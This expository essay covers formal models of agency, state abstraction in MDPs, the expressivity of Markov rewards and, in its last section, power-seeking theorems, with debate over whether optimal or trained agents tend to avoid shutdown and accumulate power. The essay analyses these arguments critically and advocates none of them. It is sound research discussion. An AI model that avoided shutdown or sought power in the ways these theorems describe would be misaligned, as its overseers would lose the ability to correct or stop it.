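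Their simplest example is a mouse that stands between two squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

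If the mouse tries to go left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. An experimenter can change the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and give the mouse enough trials to notice. The chances for left and right then swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. This change in behavior is evidence that the mouse's choice is a decision and not a fixed reflex.

A second experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The mouse also adapts to changes in how slippery the ice is. But if the experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse stands, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. So the mouse cared about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

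Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into a procedure that changes one part of a system at a time and records which other parts respond. They prove that, under five assumptions, it correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and the agents they belong to. One assumption is that every agent maximises expected utility after each change, so agents must be able to find out about the changes. Another is that no two agents share a goal. If a person and a robot assistant do, the procedure counts them as a single agent.

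Whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether it includes the process that created it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count reinforcement learning training as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. By the same test, a language model with frozen weights could qualify if it changed its plan after reading that an action now had a different effect.

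Misidentifying the agents in a system can lead to a wrong conclusion about its safety. In a common reinforcement learning design, a component called the critic predicts the reward for each action, and another called the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The system is clearly trying to influence its reward, but someone could conclude that it isn't from a diagram that may seem reasonable, in which the critic is the only agent and its goal is to predict accurately.

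The procedure finds two agents here, because the actor also adapts its choices. This shows the mistake but doesn't by itself show the system's incentives, because the method for analysing incentives applied only to single agents. A coarser diagram that merges the actor and critic into one reward-seeking agent gives the right answer. So a more detailed diagram isn't always more useful than a coarse one that puts the agent's boundary in a suitable place.

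Researchers also have to choose the variables themselves. If they leave the cheese out of their model, the procedure labels the mouse's position as the goal. If they leave out the mouse's choice, the procedure labels the position as a decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame, their term for the variables in the model.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

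In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this conclusion to agency as a whole. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system has each of these properties depends on a choice the observer makes. The four choices together make up a reference frame.

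The agent's boundary is the easiest case. The physicist Niels Bohr observed that when a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Likewise, if an AI system uses a neural network to process its observations, we can include the whole network in the agent or only its last few layers. In the second case, the agent observes the output of the earlier layers instead of the raw input. Abel and colleagues admit that choosing a boundary may just mean choosing which system to talk about, so they don't base their argument on the boundary alone.

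To be the source of its actions, a system must do more than respond to a push. A bird that flaps its wings qualifies, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton's result that whether a causal model of a situation contains an agent can depend on which variables the model uses.

We can attribute a goal to any behaviour, including the twitching of Shah's robot and even a rock's rolling downhill, so goals depend on the frame. A reward function that always gives zero also fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. We therefore need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. One candidate is to prefer simple goals. Another, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ask whether attributing a goal helps us understand the system.

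Whether a policy counts as adaptive depends on a similar choice. A policy that takes different actions in different states is adaptive if any change in output counts. But it always takes the same action in the same state, so it isn't adaptive if the rule that maps states to actions must itself change.

These examples show that people can agree about how a system works and still reach different verdicts about it, but not that every system is a borderline case. The claim about the source of action, for instance, is only that *some* situations have two plausible sets of variables that give opposite answers. A person might count as an agent in every frame that anyone would seriously use.

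Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They have not yet given a mathematical definition of a frame, a formal proof of their main claim, or a rule for choosing between frames. The speed of a train also depends on the frame of reference, but physics has an exact rule for converting speeds between frames, and no comparable rule exists for verdicts about agency.

They also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong, because people usually choose one for a purpose. An engineer who wants to know why the warehouse robot sometimes fails to turn should separate the program from the motor. Someone standing in the robot's path has good reason to treat the program and the motor as one thing.

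## When can an AI agent's world be simplified without changing the best policy?

After deciding where a robot's program ends and its environment begins, an engineer still has to choose what the program's state will contain. The program can use only what the sensors deliver. The state should also make the next step predictable from the present one, as the Markov condition requires. One video frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so designers often put several frames into the state. The number of states must also be small enough for a computer to handle. If a robot arm has to arrange 10 objects and each can be in any of 20 places, there are 20¹⁰ arrangements, or about ten trillion, and every extra object multiplies the number by 20.

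Adding detail often improves prediction but makes planning harder, so designers look for details they can drop. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of driving to a new destination in a familiar town. The driver can leave bike paths out of the plan because cars can't use them. A cyclist going to the same place would need them, so whether a detail matters depends on the available actions as well as the goal.

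### Tokens or turns

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model's text generation as a Markov decision process (MDP) in which the state is the prompt plus all the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The transition adds that token to the text.

This description is less natural when the agent uses tools. If the agent writes a 40-token command to search a folder, the search doesn't start until the command is complete. *CAPO* (2026) therefore treats the whole command as one action and builds the next state from the old state, the command and the result. *Agent-R1* (2025) also treats each whole round of interaction as an action, and lets the designer add each result to the context, summarise it or reorganise it.

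The text an AI agent reads seldom describes its whole situation. In an example from *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent playing a text game goes south and reads that it is in front of a garden. That sentence reveals only part of the game's hidden state, so the agent bases its choices on the history of the game so far.

The best policy can depend on whether each token or the whole answer counts as one time step. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1. A 10-token answer is correct half the time, and a 200-token answer with careful reasoning is correct 90% of the time. If each token is a time step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the short answer is worth 0.5 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.46, and the long one is worth 0.9 × 0.99¹⁹⁹, or about 0.12. If the whole answer is one time step, they are worth 0.5 and 0.9. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement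 Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) points out that discounting steps of thought like any other steps discourages thinking. If a thought takes 1/k as long as an ordinary action, the designer could discount it by γ^(1/k). Without discounting, the long answer is better under either choice of time step.

The level at which actions are defined also affects whether training provably converges. In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) analysed methods that sample several answers to a question, compare each answer's score with the group's average, and use a common rule to limit how far each update can move the policy. For single-turn tasks, such a method provably converges if the whole answer is one action and scores aren't rescaled by their spread. If each token is an action, there is no such guarantee in general, and for tasks with several turns neither level has one. Their own method treats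 each turn as a separate agent and updates the last turn first. It raised Qwen3-14B's average success rate on two tool-use benchmarks to 60.8%, a relative improvement of at least 43% over the older methods. Since the method also changes the order of the updates, this result doesn't show how much the choice of level contributed.

### Merging states exactly

The strictest standard condition for merging states is bisimulation. It requires any two merged states, s and t, to agree in two ways for every action a. They must give the same reward:

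R(s, a) = R(t, a)

They must also have the same probability of leading into each merged class C:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | t, a), where both sums run over the states s′ in C

Two merged states may lead to different next states, as long as we have merged those next states too. Bisimulation guarantees that the smaller model of an MDP has correct values, just as Savage's microcosm condition does for small worlds.

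Suppose a robot collects cans in a building with a hall and a storeroom, where the light is either always on or always off. The robot's location and the light together give four states. In each state, the robot can stay where it is or go to the other room. Staying in the hall earns 1 per step, because people bring cans there, and staying in the storeroom earns nothing.

| State | Going leads to | Reward for going | Reward for going if the robot needs light |
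|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, light on | Storeroom, light on | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, light off | Storeroom, light off | 0 | 0 |
| Storeroom, light on | Hall, light on | 3 | 3 |
| Storeroom, light off | Hall, light off | 3 | −1 |

In the first version, the light makes no difference, so we can merge the four states into "hall" and "storeroom". With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the hall is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and going back and forth is worth 0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9²), or about 14.2. Going back and forth is the best policy in both models.

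In the second version, the robot knocks things over in the dark, so the two storeroom states have different rewards and we can't merge them. We can't merge the two hall states either. They have the same immediate rewards, but going now leads to storeroom states in different classes.

If a designer merges both pairs anyway, the merged model has to average the rewards. With equal weights, leaving the storeroom earns (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Going back and forth seems to be worth only 4.7, so the model recommends staying in the hall. Staying is right when the light is off, but when it is on, the robot gets 10 instead of 14.2. If the designer gives the lit states 90% of the weight, the average reward rises to 2.6 and going back and forth seems to be worth 12.3. The model now recommends going back and forth even when the light is off, where it is worth −4.7. The standard definition of a merged model allows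 any weights that add up to 1, so it doesn't prevent either mistake.

### Weaker conditions

Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman classified conditions for merging states in 2006, and they summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The classification uses action values. An action's value under a policy is the expected discounted reward from taking the action now and following the policy afterwards. Each condition below is weaker than the one above it and so allows more merging. The last column concerns Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values from experience.

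| What merged states must have in common | Does planning in the merged model find a best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions into merged classes (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
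| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The last condition can fail even though it merges only states in which the robot should do the same thing. In the example of the robot that needs light, the best action in the storeroom is to leave, whether the light is on or off, so this condition lets us merge the two storeroom states while keeping the two hall states separate. But leaving the merged storeroom has an average reward of 1, so even from the lit hall, going to the storeroom seems to be worth 9, compared with 10 for staying. The robot therefore stays when it should go. To choose correctly in the hall, it needs to know how much being in the storeroom is worth, and the merge did not preserve that. The fourth condition rules out this merge because being in the storeroom is worth 15.8 with the light on and 8 with it off.

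A designer who uses the weaker conditions generally has to solve the original problem to check whether two states have the same best action and value, and then has little need for the smaller model. Walsh and colleagues think the effort can still be worthwhile if the same simplification will work for many similar tasks.

All five conditions also compare actions by their labels, which can hide similarities between situations. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking. "Advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is on the ground, and the left leg when the right is on the ground. A model can treat these two situations as the same only if it relabels the actions as well as merging states. *Realizable Abstractions*, a 2025 paper on planning at several levels of detail, likewise proves that its condition accepts some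 simplifications that bisimulation rejects.

### Merging states that are nearly alike

Few states in a realistic problem match exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, prove what happens if merged states match only roughly. Suppose that, for every action, the values under the best policy differ by at most ε between any two merged states. Then a policy that is best in the merged model loses at most

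2ε / (1 − γ)²

in the original. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 2. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so the guarantee is useful. If γ is 0.99, the formula allows a loss of 200 when no policy can earn more than 100, so it guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be much smaller, but an agent that plans far ahead needs a much closer match before this bound can reassure anyone.

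Rosas separates the error in an agent's value estimates into error from unfinished learning within the simplified model and error from the simplification itself. The total error is at most the sum of a measure of each, divided by 1 − γ. Rosas therefore recommends starting with a coarse model and refining it once the learning error falls below the simplification error. On small test problems, this approach gave nearly the best performance with much less information about states and actions.

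Other researchers train a neural network to find the states. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), the network compresses the agent's observations into a state. Training pushes this state to include everything needed to predict the current reward, and to predict the next compressed state as well as is possible from the full history. The state should then leave out a moving background that affects neither. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps explain why training a network to predict its own next state can find a bisimulation without measuring the distances between states.

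The right simplification may also depend on the agent's abilities. *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) merges histories that an agent with a given memory size and planning horizon cannot tell apart. If developers give the agent more memory, they may have to separate some of those histories again.

### Goals that no reward can express

The conditions for merging states assume a fixed reward function. If the goal changes, a safe merge can become unsafe. For example, a robot that has to save electricity needs to know whether the light is on, so it can't merge states that differ only in the light. A state can also contain everything needed to predict the next step and still contain too little to express the designer's goal.

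The AI researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined this hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. They imagined Alice, who has a task in mind, designing a reward function for Bob, an agent that maximises reward. If Alice specifies the task as a set of acceptable policies, a reward function expresses it when all of those policies are optimal and no others are.

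No Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Any of the four directions is acceptable, but the state doesn't record which one the agent chose before.

Their two-state example shows the difficulty most clearly. We can picture a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms and should ring a bell in exactly one of them. The two acceptable policies are to ring only in the first room and to ring only in the second. If both are optimal, then ringing and staying silent must be equally good in each room. But then ringing in both rooms is also optimal, and so is never ringing.

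Such failures are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Sets whose policies were less alike were less likely to have one. But they also found an efficient algorithm that either produces a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. The algorithm needs an exact description of the environment, and Alice may need one too, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them.

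### When the reward hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a Markov reward can represent preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which is better.

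The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when we add the same first step t to two histories, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The extra step may shrink the difference between the two histories, but it can't reverse it. When all five axioms hold, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest. The discount may vary from step to step, which makes the theorem cover tasks that end as well as tasks that continue forever.

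The bell task violates the fifth axiom. After ringing in the first room, the robot should prefer silence in the second, but after silence in the first, it should prefer ringing. Changing the first action reverses the preference, as changing the location did in Savage's picnic example.

Caution about risk can violate the same axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. Suppose both first rewards are equally likely, and the agent's goal is the average total minus three times its variance. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward gives a total of exactly 1 every time, for a score of 1. An agent can't follow this better policy if its state doesn't record the first reward.

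Other goals violate the standard axioms. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study agents whose preferences violate continuity, for example because no amount of speed could make up for a lower chance of safety. Such an agent needs a reward made of two numbers, with the second mattering only when the first is tied. They show that its optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties of ordinary ones. Abel and Ho list several other ways to specify goals, including average reward and temporal logic, which can specify the order of events. These methods can express goals that Markov rewards can't, and many still work with dynamic programming, the standard method of solving an MDP, which calculates each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. So a task that Markov rewards can't express may only need a different way of scoring policies.

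### The price of remembering

The other remedy is to enlarge the state. If the robot's state also records whether it rang the bell in the previous room, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite in the current room expresses the task exactly. This takes four states instead of two, not counting the first step.

When nobody knows which facts about the past will matter, the designer can put the whole history into the state. Any preferences that satisfy the four standard axioms can then be represented by a reward function, where the reward at each step equals the increase in the utility of the agent's history. But the model becomes enormous. With only two observations and two actions, there are 4¹⁰ possible ten-step histories, more than a million. No history occurs twice in a run, so the agent must work out which histories are similar before it can learn from experience. And as with the twitching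 robot, a reward that can depend on the entire history can fit any behaviour.

If a language-model agent's state is its full context, a designer can reward it for any property of the text, such as never contradicting itself. However, the number of possible states grows quickly. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than a billion two-token continuations, and the computation grows with the length of the text.

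*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reduces the computation needed for long reasoning by making the model reason in chunks of fixed size, such as 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the system deletes everything except the prompt and a short passage from the end of the chunk. The model learns to put whatever it will need into that passage. In effect, this merges all lines of reasoning on the same problem that end in the same passage into one state. A reward that depends only on the shortened text can't penalise the model for contradicting something it wrote two chunks earlier, unless the passage mentions it.

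## Do power-seeking theorems depend on how states are counted?

Nobody yet knows what goals future AI systems will have, so some researchers have asked what behavior would be best under *most* reward functions, rather than under one a designer has chosen. To answer, they have to count or weigh reward functions, and the result can depend on how many states the model contains.

The power-seeking theorems grew out of the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. It holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival or resources. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants people to look happy would both usually fail if switched off. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares gave a formal argument for the thesis, but they assumed that the agent's goals depend on resources. Turner, Smith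 and colleagues tried to do without that assumption in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which first appeared in 2019 and was published in its final version in 2021.

### Power as an average over goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a reward function R, let V\*(s) be the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. They subtract the reward for s itself, because the agent can't change where it already is. Then they average over reward functions and rescale, so that the result stays finite as the discount factor γ approaches 1:

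POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which explains an early version of the paper, gives a simple example. An agent can take some candy or wait. If it waits, it can then have chocolate or hug a friend. It stays forever with whichever of the three it picks. Suppose every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that took the candy has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that waited has a POWER of 2/3, because it can pick the higher of two such numbers, which is 2/3 on average.

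When γ is close to 1, waiting is also the best move for two-thirds of reward functions, because each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting. But if the agent cares only about the next step, waiting is best for half of reward functions, because the waiting state and the candy state are equally likely to have the higher reward.

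A move that leads to more POWER isn't always best for most goals. In another example from the paper, one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first is best for only a third of goals because it is a detour for the rest. Turner and colleagues therefore prove separate results about which states have more POWER and which acts tend to be optimal.

### What "most" means

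The final version of the paper takes any reward function and considers all the ways of permuting its rewards among the states, rather than assuming independent random rewards. Mathematicians call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. "Most" reward functions favour going right over going left if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour right as strictly favour left.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or escape and end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

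| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Death is best in two of the six rows and survival in four. We can also see this without listing every row. Whenever death is best, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. So for each row where death is best, there are two different rows where survival is best.

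The proof in the 2021 paper extends this idea from single outcomes to whole regions of an environment. Suppose the region on the right contains a relabelled copy of the region on the left, so that we can pair each state on the left with its own state on the right, and every path the agent could take on the left has a matching path on the right. Swapping the rewards of paired states turns any reward function that makes left strictly better into one that makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so those that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

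Such copies are hard to find when the agent discounts the future, because the paths have to match step by step. The condition is easier to meet if the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because only the states it keeps visiting in the long run matter. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend not to end up in any particular state they could stay in forever, as long as there are others. Modellers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so in those models these agents tend to avoid shutdown.

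The paper concludes that such agents would generally stop us from switching them off if they could. It also conjectures that agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But the paper acknowledges in a footnote that its theorems count every member of an orbit once, although designers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

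Real AI agents rarely find the best possible policy and seldom observe the full state. Turner and Tadepalli's result requires neither. It covers any decision procedure with an adjustable input, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever it favours A, permuting the input makes it favour B. If n permutations do this and never produce the same input twice, then at least n times as many inputs in each orbit favour B as favour A.

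Many procedures qualify, including some that learn from trial and error. A procedure that always makes the same choice doesn't qualify, and neither does a learning algorithm that can't learn to reach B. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could make it go to another room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

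Their analysis of this game also shows that the result depends on what the rewards are attached to. If goals rank only the first action, most of them favour something other than "down", because the player has four other actions at the start. If goals instead rank what happens later, and the player will die unless it goes down, most of them favour "down".

The same happens with leaving the first room. If every screen the game could show after 1,000 steps has its own reward, nearly all goals favour leaving, because far more of those screens can be reached only by leaving. Suppose instead that the reward depends only on which items the player has collected, and that the player can find a key in the first room and a sword in another. The proof then pairs each goal that values the key more with one that values the sword more, and guarantees only that at least half of goals favour leaving. The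 real share may be higher, since a player who can collect both has a reason to leave whichever item the goal values more.

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of reward because it treats the reward function as the trained agent's goal. In his view, reward is a signal that changes a neural network during training, and the network need not end up pursuing reward. He considered the 2022 paper more realistic. His objection to the post would apply however we counted the states.

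### Splitting an end state

Another of Turner's examples shows the effect of counting most clearly. An agent can go down to a single end state, where it stays forever, or go right and eventually choose among three end states. If the rewards are independent random numbers and γ is close to 1, each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so 75% of goals favour going right.

Now describe the single end state in more detail, so that it becomes k states. They might differ only in which of k lamps in a locked cupboard is on. If the agent can choose among these copies and each has its own random reward, there are 3 + k equally likely candidates for the best end state. The share of goals that favour going right is

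3 / (3 + k)

If the copies must all have the same reward, the share stays at 75%. In the last column of the table, each copy has its own reward but chance decides which copy the agent gets, so going down is worth the average of the copies' rewards.

| Copies of the end state | Agent chooses the copy | Copies share one reward | Chance chooses the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 83% |
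| 9 | 25% | 75% | 86% |
| 97 | 3% | 75% | 87% |

All the figures are for going right. The same physical situation can give almost any figure, depending on how many copies there are, who controls them and whether goals distinguish between them. The Laplace rule has the same weakness. The theorem is true in every case. When there are more than three copies and the agent can choose among them, the end states below contain a relabelled version of those on the right, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going down.

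### A log of past actions

Critics of the theorems found a way to split every state at once. One imagined a student who records everything they do in a blog that nobody reads. If the blog's contents are part of the state, no two courses of action lead to the same state. The diagram of the environment becomes a tree, and if the student always has the same number of options, every branch splits into the same number of new branches.

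Suppose the agent in Turner's example always has two buttons, and that after it has gone down, pressing them only adds an entry to a log. After ten presses there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible logs, of which 512 begin with "down" and 512 with "right". If each log has its own random reward, exactly half of goals favour each move. The 75% has become 50%, although the log affects nothing else.

In the usual model of text generation, the text so far is already such a log. Turner agreed that when a chatbot is modelled this way and can always add another message, even after the customer has left, most goals do not favour any particular kind of message.

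But he argued that the original result still holds if we keep the same goals in the larger model. In the model without a log, a goal assigns a reward to each situation, so in the larger model we give equal rewards to states that differ only in their logs. The share of goals that favour going right is then 75% again. The result disappears only if we give every logged state a new random reward, which replaces the original goals with goals about exact sequences of button presses, like that of Shah's twitching robot.

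The critic answered that a model that records the position of every atom already contains a log, because past actions leave traces everywhere. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, one could in principle work out most past actions from the present state. Turner replied that an agent stops leaving ordinary traces once it is destroyed. For example, a security camera can't record the choices of a robot that no longer exists, so the usual argument for survival still applies. The critic then suggested sealing the robot in a box, where it could keep moving and leaving traces but affect nothing outside. If every arrangement of atoms has its own random reward, life in the box offers as many options as life outside, but most people would regard the box as a form of shutdown.

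Turner's argument about carrying goals over seems right. It explains the 75%, which comes from assuming that goals are about coarse features of the situation, such as which end state the agent reaches, rather than the log or individual atoms. That assumption is plausible for most goals that people would give an AI, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

### Does the agent's interface fix the model?

Turner also denied that theorists are free to choose the states. To train an agent, a developer has to choose how to encode its observations and actions. These encodings and the way the environment works together determine the MDP, provided that the agent's observations satisfy the Markov condition. The claim that Pac-Man's death is really an enormous number of different states is therefore a claim about the program, and we can check that it is false. If it were true, Turner added, optimal policies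 would tend to choose death.

Critics answered that somebody chose the interface. One critic proposed a version of Pac-Man with only three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and survival. Survival and death then have one end state each, so survival has no advantage. Developers wouldn't use this version, because an agent needs to see more of the maze to play well. They also wouldn't use one with countless death states, because it would be too hard to learn. But many other interfaces would be usable.

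Turner replied that we can investigate which interfaces developers are likely to use, ask what goals the agent might have under each one, and then apply the theorems. He thought it plausible that the choice of interface would make little difference in practice, but he didn't argue for this.

He is right that nobody can add states to an existing system just by imagining them. But the interface determines only which rewards a developer could specify. A camera produces different data whenever the light changes, and a robot that uses the camera may not care about the light. In the 2021 paper's version of Pac-Man, the game-over screen shows the final configuration, so different deaths can produce different screens. Counting what the interface can distinguish may therefore be as misleading as counting logs, because we need to know which differences the agent cares about.

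### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it can only do things like count sheep there. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions favour entering it. In Turner's example, if Dreamland had 297 states, going right would be the best choice for only 1% of goals.

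Thorstad argues that this creates a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, designers could easily remove the danger by providing one. If sophisticated agents would realise that all its states are much the same, and value them alike, then counting states is not a good way to predict behaviour, and the fact that shutdown is a single state doesn't show that agents will avoid it.

A defender of the theorems can accept that most reward functions favour Dreamland and still deny that this solution would work on trained agents. An agent would enter Dreamland only if it valued something there more than anything outside. People who train a robot to collect cans don't reward it for counting sheep in Dreamland, so the robot has no obvious reason to go there.

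With this reply, the defender can accept that agents would value the states of Dreamland alike and still claim that most agents would avoid shutdown. The defender can say that the outcomes outside Dreamland differ in ways that agents care about, such as how many cans there are, while those inside do not. This seems the best response, but it depends on evidence about what agents care about, and Thorstad is right that the theorem provides none.

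He also objects that the theorems are about keeping options open, which is very different from taking power from humanity. An agent with more power in this sense can better achieve its goals, whatever they are, which might include helping people or saving the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that their results about avoiding shutdown extend to accumulating resources.

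### Why should permuted goals matter?

Thorstad's other main objection is that facts about permuted goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, he robs her. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values, and helping has the highest value in only six of them. But nobody would conclude that the man had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. His upbringing and his capacity for moral learning explain his values, and adding more crimes to the list doesn't change either.

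Suppose every text that a language model could write had its own random reward. Stopping now leads to one text, while continuing can lead to billions, so the highest reward would almost always come from continuing. Yet language models stop after answering a question, because their training rewards them for stopping there.

The counting argument might still be informative if an agent could easily have ended up with the permuted goals. Thorstad doubts that this is true of an intelligent system with reasonably good training data. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and correctly explained what was wrong with the plan, but a single conversation is weak evidence about how an agent would act in an unfamiliar situation.

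Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a more direct reply. They accept that training shapes an agent's goals, but point out that it may not fully determine them. They define the training-compatible goals as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

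Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a new situation where it can shut down or continue. They assume that it can't return to any state it visited in training. Permuting the rewards of the new states therefore doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent cares enough about the future.

Suppose a goal makes shutdown the best choice. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can visit repeatedly, the agent can collect the larger reward again and again, so it prefers to continue. If there are n such states, continuing is the best choice under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or at least 75% with three states and 90% with nine.

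This figure still depends on how we describe the states. If we merge three repeatable states into one, the guarantee falls from 75% to 50%. But the actual share can be much higher than the guarantee, because in this model shutdown earns its reward only once. If γ is 0.99, a state that the agent can enter immediately and stay in is worth 100 times its reward, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than 100 times that state's reward. Splitting shutdown into nine copies would hardly change the actual share.

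The conclusion is therefore less sensitive to the number of states than Turner's 75%, but it depends more on how the model assigns rewards over time. In the 2021 paper, the agent receives the reward for shutdown at every later step, so continuing has no such advantage. If rewards could be negative, an agent that lost 1 unit at every step would have good reason to stop.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, with equal chances. CoinRun gives a reason to doubt this. If the rewards for new states were unrelated to the rewards for old ones, the agent should have behaved erratically once the coin moved. Instead, it kept pursuing one of the two simple goals that fitted its training. Training had narrowed the possibilities far more than a random permutation would, even though it had not determined which goal the agent would learn.

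### Which goals should count for more?

Any figure for "most goals" depends on how much weight each goal gets. In Turner's example with nine copies of the lower end state, 75% of the goals that treat the copies as one outcome favour going right, compared with 25% of the goals that distinguish them. If half of an agent's possible goals are of each kind, the overall share is 50%. If nine-tenths treat the copies as one outcome, it is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%.

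The critic who raised the blog example suggested weighting goals by how likely we are to meet an AI that has them, and expected goals with short descriptions to be more likely. Describing a goal that gives each of 1,024 logs its own random reward takes 1,024 numbers, while describing one that ignores the log takes only a few. If simpler goals get more weight, the log should make little difference.

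Turner agreed that people's goals for AI systems have a lot of structure, and he expected instrumental convergence to hold for such goals in practice. But he was not convinced that simplicity alone would restore the result, because some simple goals, such as "start by pressing the left button twice", mention the log. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the goals, so this approach moves part of the problem from the choice of states to the choice of language.

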